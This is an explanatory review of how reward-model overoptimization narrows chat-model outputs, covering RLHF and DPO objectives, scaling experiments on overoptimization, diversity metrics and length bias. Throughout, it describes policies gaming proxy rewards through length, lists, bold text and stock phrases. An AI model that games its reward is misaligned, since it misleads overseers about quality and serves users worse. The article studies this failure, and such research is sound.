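# Reward-model overoptimization as a cause of narrowed language model outputs

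## How reward models are trained and optimized, and what narrowing means

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Several further stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into a chat model, which answers questions and follows instructions. Chat models are more useful than base models, but their outputs are less varied. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated requests for a story with the same title produce much the same characters, events and style. Many chat models also favour long answers, hedged claims and stock phrases. Researchers call a large loss of variety "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse".

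One explanation for narrowed outputs is reward-model overoptimization. The reward model is a second network that scores answers during post-training, and its scores match human judgement imperfectly. Training that pushes hard for high scores will produce answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. Rival explanations are that optimizing a perfectly accurate reward would cause the same narrowing, that the human preferences behind the reward are themselves narrow, or that other stages of training cause most of the narrowing.

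### From base model to chat model

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained the base model to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked the answers. The developers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusted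 the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. This last stage starts from a model called the reference policy, written π_ref, and keeps the policy close to it.

Developers have since changed parts of this process. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) how to fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, while still aiming at the same optimum. DPO is still prone to reward errors, because the policy's own probabilities act as an implicit reward that can be wrong in the same ways. Other pipelines add a stage with a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check, such as whether a number is correct or a test passes. The open model family Olmo 3, for example, goes through supervised fine-tuning,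 then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). A learned reward is therefore only one of several influences on a current chat model.

### How comparisons become scores

Raters say which of two answers they like better. They do not hand out points, so something has to convert choices into scores, and the usual converter is the Bradley-Terry formula:

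P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. Only the gap between two scores matters, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer A, and a gap of 1.39 means that 80% do.

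The formula also discards information about how raters disagree. An 80% preference for A produces a score gap of 1.39 whether all raters lean mildly towards A or one in five firmly wants B.

### The objective and its optimum

In the last step, training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

expected r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers y from the trained policy π, where π_ref is the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree. A policy that discards half of the reference policy's answers, by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL divergence of about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Beta (β) sets how heavily the KL divergence is penalized, so a smaller β means harder optimization of the reward.

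Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that without the penalty, a policy that always gives the same top-scoring answer is optimal even when other answers score just as high.

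With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has a closed form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the results are then rescaled to sum to one. Two answers are enough to see what this does. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often and 80% of raters prefer A. The odds implied by the raters are 4 to 1. Dividing the reward gap by β raises those odds to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 they become 4 to the tenth power, about a million to one. The example comes from Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, who put the usual range of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The same arithmetic for other splits gives these shares for answer A:

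| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | about 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | about 100% |

The reference policy does little to prevent narrowing once the reward gap is large. Even if it had favoured B by 9 to 1, the 80% majority for A would still raise A's probability to 99.999% at β = 0.1. This happens even though the reward model in these examples reproduces the raters' split without error.

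The formula describes where a perfect optimizer would end up. A real run takes a limited number of steps on sampled answers and may stop well short, so the table shows which way training pushes a model better than it predicts how any particular model will turn out.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and changes no weights. The reference policy writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This also moves the distribution of answers away from the reference policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to get a comparable amount of optimization, so equal KL under the two methods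 does not mean equal optimization of the reward.

### Overoptimization and two kinds of error

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the gold reward is the score an experiment treats as the truth. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy past the point where the gold reward begins to fall. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern. Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

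Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy has become better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, so the problem is in what the proxy measures.

A proxy can go wrong in two places. One is estimation error, a gap between the reward model's score and the score its human raters would give. It may arise because the network cannot fit the preferences, because there were too few comparisons, or because the reward model overfitted to them. Lambert uses the term "estimation error" only for overfitting. His example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because they happen to raise the score is a clear case of estimation error, since no rater asked for those tokens.

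Specification error is a gap between what raters say when they compare answers and what people want on reflection. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) stress that a reward model learns from human approval, which can differ from what is good. They cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. A reward model that matched those evaluators perfectly would miss the same errors. Raters may also differ from users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

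The distinction matters for answer length, for example. Suppose raters who see two otherwise equal answers pick the longer one 65% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap is then 0.62, and a reward model that adds 0.62 points for the extra length is accurate. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the longer answer 99.8% of the time, starting from an even split, even though there is no estimation error. There may still be a specification error if the same people would have been happier with the short answers after a week of using the system. Suppose instead that raters do not care about length, but the longer answers in the training comparisons were also better informed, and the reward model learned to use length as a shortcut. The chat model's answers also grow long in this case, but because of estimation error.

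Nobody could distinguish the two cases using only the chat model's answers. They also need different remedies. More and better-chosen comparisons should weaken the shortcut, but if the raters actually prefer such answers, the comparisons would only confirm that preference. Experiments that use a second reward model as the gold reward, as Gao and colleagues did to save the cost of human labels, can detect only estimation error, because the gold model stands in for the raters and its scores are treated as correct.

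### Style, content and stance

Language model outputs can become less varied in at least three ways. Slocum and colleagues list repetitive structure and word choice, more uniform approaches to problems, and a narrower range of social perspectives.

Narrowing of style affects an answer's length, layout, hedges and stock phrases. Ouyang and colleagues listed long, hedging answers to simple questions as a fault of InstructGPT. Narrowing of content affects what the answer contains, such as the plot of a story or the method of a proof. When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024, for a random person's first name, city and occupation, it gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time.

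Narrowing of stance concerns which side an answer takes on a contested question. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four options draw 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the public; a model that puts 99% of its probability on the leading option has lost nearly all of that spread. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, separate two forms of the problem. In default collapse, a model concentrates on one perspective when the prompt specifies none. In steerability loss, it can no longer adopt another perspective reliably when a user asks for it. (Their objective is the one given above with β inverted, so in their notation a larger β means harder optimization.)

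These losses can occur separately. For example, a model can vary its wording freely but take the same side every time. Not every loss is bad, either. Rafailov and colleagues remark that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers.

### Measuring variety

Narrowing can be measured among answers to the same prompt or among answers to different prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both, using 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Per-input diversity is the variety within each set of 16, averaged over the prompts, and it falls when a model keeps giving the same reply to one question. They measured cross-input diversity by taking one answer per prompt and calculating the variety among those 500 answers, which falls when replies to unrelated questions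 become more alike. In their experiments with models built from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, RLHF reduced per-input diversity substantially compared with supervised fine-tuning, and reduced cross-input diversity less.

Measuring narrowing also requires choosing a metric. Distinct n-grams count the different runs of n consecutive words in a set of answers, relative to the total number of runs. Kirk and colleagues used a version that corrects for the metric's bias towards short outputs. Embedding distance measures differences in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, and the metric is one minus the average cosine similarity between vectors. A third metric applies a classifier to pairs of sentences and counts contradictions as variety and entailments as sameness. In slides on the work, Kirk and Mediratta labelled the three as form, content and logical diversity. These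 are close to style, content and stance but don't match them exactly. For example, two answers can contradict each other over a date, which is not a difference in stance. It is safer to measure stance directly, as Dierking and colleagues did by counting how often a model chose each side of a value conflict.

Average distance becomes less sensitive as variety grows. For a sample split evenly among two, four or eight completely different answers, the average dissimilarity is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted from ecology in *The Vendi Score*, is 2, 4 and 8 for the same samples. To compute it, one puts the similarity of every pair of n answers into an n-by-n table, divides by n, takes the eigenvalues (which sum to one, like probabilities) and exponentiates their entropy. The result is an effective number of different answers, from 1 when all are identical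 to n when none resemble each other. It also reflects uneven proportions, so 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares count as about 1.4 kinds of thing, not 2. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, a taxonomy from 2026, places the Vendi score among the measures of how a whole sample is distributed. The score can detect only differences that the similarity function captures, so it will miss a collapse of tone if the embedding ignores tone.

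Whether a model's outputs appear to have narrowed can depend on how variety is measured. In Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that variety of wording held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell. Quality also affects the measurement, since a base model's answers differ partly because some of them are wrong or incoherent. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* therefore measures variety only among answers that pass a quality threshold.

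### Errors, or the reward as given?

At the reward stage, variety can be lost through errors in the reward or through optimizing the reward as given. The two-answer case shows the difference. Suppose raters like both answers equally and the reference policy gives them equally often. An accurate reward model leaves them at 50% each, whatever β is. If the reward model errs by half a point in favour of one answer, that answer's probability rises to 99.3% at β = 0.1, and the error accounts for the entire loss. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, an accurate reward model produces a collapse at least as complete at the same β, and error accounts for none of it. Faithful narrowing is loss of variety that would occur even if the reward model had no errors.

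Errors can also preserve variety: if a reward model wrongly gave the 80% favourite and its rival the same score, the language model would keep producing both. A reward model may therefore have errors, and answers may narrow under it, without the errors causing the narrowing. Establishing the cause also requires knowing how much the answers would have narrowed under an accurate reward, with the same reference policy and β.

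## What the scaling experiments on overoptimization found

Reward-model errors can narrow a chat model's answers only to the extent that training exploits them. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how this exploitation grows as optimization gets stronger, using a large reward model in place of human raters.

### The 2022 experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The researchers sampled pairs of answers, scored them with the gold model and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and held back another 10,000 for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 against each proxy, using best-of-n in some runs and PPO in others, and recorded the gold score throughout.

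The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. In one example from the paper, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and a single question does not follow them neatly.

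To describe the curves, the researchers used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, because KL behaves like a squared distance. With the initial policy's average reward set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold reward R well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b are constants for a given proxy. The paper calls them α and β, but b is unrelated to the KL weight β. For best-of-n, a is the initial gain per unit of distance, and b sets how quickly that gain shrinks with further movement. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small movements, as the researchers acknowledge.

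Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the peak heights.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
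| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | a/b | exp(a/b) |

(One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning behave differently past the peak. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples, which is impractical. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. In the PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and a policy loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

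Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score itself.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every size, and only b fell as the proxy grew. The KL at the peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a small drop in b moves the peak a long way. If a/b is 3, for example, cutting b by a quarter raises it to 4 and increases the KL at the peak more than sevenfold.

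Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a clear difference, but training four times on the same comparisons was no better than training once. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

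Policy size affected overoptimization less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost as large. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) also found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger policies gain less from a fixed reward model. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and later results are more mixed.

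Their most surprising result is that the KL penalty worked like stopping the run early. Across several values of the penalty weight β, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Even without the penalty, PPO slows the drift by limiting how far each update can move from a recent policy.

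### Noise and systematic error

Gao and colleagues interpreted their coefficients with the help of a taxonomy of Goodhart's law by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then means choosing partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score s is

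s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

When the gold reward and the noise in the proxy have equal variances, each extra point of proxy score corresponds to an average gain of half a point in gold reward. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, so noise of this kind cannot explain a rise followed by a decline.

The researchers attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the policy towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They think b mostly reflects such failures, while noise explains why a is lower than the slope of the proxy score. They expected causal Goodhart, where a feature correlates with quality without causing it, to look much like noise in their curves. They thought their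 models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates the reward model. These are interpretations of fitted curves, since the researchers did not vary the kinds of error separately.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if a reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not vanishingly rare, some policies can earn unlimited proxy reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. With light-tailed error, the optimal policy keeps getting more useful as the penalty is relaxed. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which is hard to reconcile with a falling gold score unless the error also depends on the type of answer, as in extremal Goodhart.

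Noise and systematic error would also narrow outputs in different ways. Independent noise favors a few answers to each prompt that happen to be scored too high, and these may have nothing in common from one prompt to the next. An error tied to a feature such as length pushes the answers to every prompt in the same direction. If reward errors cause stock phrases and uniformly long answers, those errors are probably systematic.

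### The same hump without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern under DPO. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. They plotted how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, since there was no proxy score to plot.

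The win rate rose and then fell with KL under all three methods. Loosely constrained runs often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so these experiments are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for any particular equation describing it.

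The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately and relied more on length than the larger models did, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly overoptimized at all. This effect of policy size need not contradict the 2022 result, because enlarging a DPO policy also enlarges its implicit reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models are more robust.

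Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that don't determine a single best policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the two stay equally likely. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B meets this condition, but so does one that gives almost all its probability to C and splits the rest evenly. Training can therefore replace two answers that raters liked equally with one they never judged. In a small simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the comparisons.

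### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons help, but they gave no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The derivation treats answering a prompt as a selection problem. There is a large stock of responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, a random share q of them (p in the paper) is relevant. The policy must pick one relevant response using M comparisons, and it may move at most K nats from a base policy that ignores rewards.

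Suppose rewards are normal under the base policy, with standard deviation σ. By a standard inequality, a KL budget of K nats then limits the gain in average reward to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This growth with √K matches the early part of the 2022 best-of-n curve, where reward rises in proportion to d = √K.

The number of comparisons also caps the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2qM of those are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than the best of these 2qM. The expected maximum of N normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N), so the cap is about σ√(2 log(2qM)).

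The researchers construct a policy that comes close to this limit. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses no more than M comparisons and yields a full ranking. The policy draws about e^K relevant responses at random from the ranked set and returns the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. Its gain has the same form as the limit, with √M in place of M. Since log √M is half of log M, the two differ by a factor of at most about √2 when the budgets are large. Noisy votes change the constants but not the form.

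The experiments used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, Aouad and colleagues found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They also tried reweighting the samples by the exponential of the proxy score, which imitates an ideal KL-penalized policy.

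For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the labels were noisy, log M did marginally better than √(log M). The square root had a statistically reliable advantage over log M only for the two larger proxies. Each fit rests on ten reward models, so the data firmly support logarithmic growth but support the square root more weakly. The law fitted even though the gold rewards were visibly skewed on the four prompts the researchers checked.

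In practice, K should increase by the same amount as log(qM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. With ten times as many comparisons, K should rise by only 2.3 nats. If q is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by about a tenth.

Two features of the law limit this advice. It describes the best gain available, so it predicts a plateau and doesn't explain the later fall in gold reward. It also assumes that the policy uses KL efficiently, and Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. PPO uses KL much less efficiently. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), policies were still improving at up to about 50 nats, although the reward models were trained on at most about 4,000 comparisons and log 4,000 is only 8.3. A developer using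 PPO could use the law's logarithmic trend but not its number of nats.

### Repeated rounds and newer reward models

Developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues predicted how much this would help. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay the same, adding up the rounds gives

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

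Repetition should therefore add b·d·log k to the gold reward, because each reward model has to extrapolate less far. It should not reduce the effect of ordinary noise, which is included in a.

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of repeated training with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. In the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats from their starting point ended with negative gold scores. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed in later rounds, most of all when each new reward model trained on the pooled comparisons from every round. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

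These results support the general idea better than the formula. Gao and colleagues had assumed that distances add up from round to round, as they would if each round continued from the last policy. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model. When they continued from the latest policy, it failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to falling entropy. The policy had concentrated its probability on so few continuations that further training had few alternatives to learn from.

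In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that write out a verdict on which of two stories is better. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policies had 0.6 to 8 billion. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes provided the gold verdicts. The policies were trained with online DPO, in which the judge compares new pairs of stories from the current policy.

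Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of how good a policy it would train. Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the answer-only judges trained policies with higher peak gold ratings. One reasoning judge trained better policies at 79.2% accuracy than it did later at 82.3%. These results count against the earlier suggestion that proxies with equal test error are equally robust, although the two types of judge also differed in how they were trained.

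Under reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier. The gold rating peaked at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and step 320 for the 4-billion one, while the two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run. Gao and colleagues located their peaks by KL rather than by step, so the larger policies may simply have reached the same KL sooner. In a separate sweep, lower values of β mostly gave higher gold ratings, and the lowest value tried gave the highest. Those runs may never have reached the point where the gold rating starts to fall.

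The theoretical analysis in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) allows the true reward to rise and then fall as optimization increases, but also to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

### KL is not a measure of variety

Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues recorded rewards and KL but did not measure variety. Rafailov and colleagues concentrated on win rates, KL and answer length. KL measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. Policies that have moved far have often lost variety, but a policy can move the same distance towards more variety or less, so KL cannot replace a measurement of variety.

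KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't measure loss of variety. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training makes them equally likely. Variety has increased, and the KL divergence is 1.61 nats. The divergence is also 1.61 nats when training reduces five equally likely answers to one.

Moving away from the reference policy can still reduce variety, but the KL divergence limits how much. If training confines a policy to answers that had a total probability of p under the reference policy, and keeps their relative proportions, each remaining answer becomes 1/p times as likely and the KL divergence is log(1/p). Changing the proportions as well can only increase it.

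Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of about 1.84 nats from the original policy. Keeping only a fraction p of the policy's answers, by probability, gives a divergence of log(1/p), which equals 1.84 when p is about 0.16. Best-of-16 therefore moves the policy as far as discarding 84% of its answers would. It does not rule out any answer, but about 94% of its choices come from the highest-scoring 16%. Readers would lose little variety if that 16% included every kind of plot and the rest told the same plots badly, but nearly every other story would disappear if the top 16% all told the same one.

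At a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, a policy cannot confine itself to outputs that together have less than about 16% probability under the reference policy. At the 50 nats or more of a long PPO run, this minimum is too low to guarantee any variety. However, high KL does not prove that content has collapsed. If a policy opens every answer with a phrase that the reference policy used once in a thousand times, the phrase alone adds 6.9 nats, even if everything after it is as varied as before.

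Policies with the same expected reward and KL can still differ in variety. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) picks the policy with the highest entropy among those that have at least as much expected reward as the usual KL-penalized optimum and no more KL. Its entropy cannot be lower than the usual optimum's, because the usual optimum also meets both conditions. Developers cannot protect variety simply by raising β. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that this also keeps the policy close to a model that suits people's preferences less well.

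The study by Raychev and colleagues contains one direct observation of narrowing. They examined stored stories from a 4-billion-parameter policy in two settings, taken at the point where the gold rating peaked. In one setting, which used an answer-only judge, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line. Overoptimization by definition starts after the gold peak, so this uniformity appeared before it. The check covered only surface features, and a shared first line is weak evidence of how similar the plots were.

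In most of these experiments, including Raychev and colleagues', the gold ratings came from a learned model. But the general pattern also appears when outputs are scored against known answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rises and then falls as n grows. Stories have no known answers to score against. Raychev and colleagues' gold model was trained on stories written by people and agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but it was then used to rate stories unlike any in its training data. The proxy judges were trained on its outputs and belonged to the same model family. If the gold model and the proxy both overrated that opening line, the policy could exploit their shared error while its gold rating kept rising.

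## The view that policies exploit reward-model errors, and the evidence from length

The scaling experiments show that training exploits errors in a reward model, but they do not identify the errors. Researchers who blame reward errors for uniform answers argue that, in the comparisons used to train a reward model, the better answer is often also longer or more neatly formatted. On their account, the reward model learns to give points for those surface features, and optimization then pushes every answer towards them.

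Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trace reward hacking to imperfect reward models, which approximate their labelers badly and rely on too few of them. A policy can raise its score more easily by changing an answer's format than by improving its content. PPO and online DPO also repeatedly score and train on the policy's own answers, so a small bias can grow over a run. Lambert's example of gaming a proxy, in the textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, is a model that gives verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful. He considers it an open question which type of error produces such failures.

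### How a small bonus spreads

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus a bonus for one feature:

proxy(y) = r(y) + w · f(y)

Here r is the score that an error-free reward model would give, f(y) is 1 if answer y has the feature and 0 if it does not, and w is the size of the bonus. Putting this proxy into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) · exp(w · f(y) / β)

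Without the last factor, this is the optimum under an accurate reward. The last factor multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by exp(w/β). With a bonus of 0.2 and a β of 0.05, that is exp(4), or about 55. A bonus of 0.2 is a small error, since it means predicting a 55–45 split where raters are evenly divided. But with this bonus and β, a feature that would appear in 10% of answers under an accurate reward appears in 86%.

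The multiplier is the same for every prompt, so answers to unrelated questions become alike. Suppose an accurate reward would produce bulleted lists in 5% of answers to one prompt, 20% of answers to a second and 50% of answers to a third. The bonus raises these shares to 74%, 93% and 98%.

Under the formula, all answers with the feature receive the same multiplier, so their relative proportions do not change. A bonus for lists, for example, leaves the contents of the lists as varied as they would have been under an accurate reward. Content narrows only if the answers with the feature also have something else in common. The simple version of this mechanism therefore predicts uniform style much more directly than uniform content.

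Reward models can pick up such a bonus because many reward functions explain the same comparisons, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They call a feature spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the other features are fixed, and note that comparisons can fail to distinguish a spurious feature from a relevant one.

Zhang and colleagues showed that a small amount of biased data can make a reward model favour a format. They removed every comparison containing a list from a dataset of about 72,000 pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two answers that differed only in whether they used a list, this model chose the list 51% of the time. Adding biased comparisons equal to 0.7% of the data raised the figure to 77.5%. The same amount of biased data about bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The researchers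 then used reward models with planted biases to label answers for DPO, and the trained policy used the favoured formats more often. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how large such errors are in ordinary data.

### What happened to length under PPO

Length is easy to count, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly than any other surface feature. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains 19,600 human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of technical answers, with preferences based on upvotes. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, labelled automatically by whether the prompt asked for a good or a bad reply.

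| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

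The correlations are averages within sets of eight answers to the same prompt. To calculate the share of the gain not due to length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly the whole gain came from moving to longer bands. The Stack figure may understate the role of length, because the answers were close to the maximum length before PPO began. On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after training also overlapped little, so the researchers repeated the calculation on runs with three times the KL penalty. The shares not due to length were then 15%, 57% and 19%. The calculation only divides up the reward gain, and it cannot show whether the extra tokens contained anything that raters wanted.

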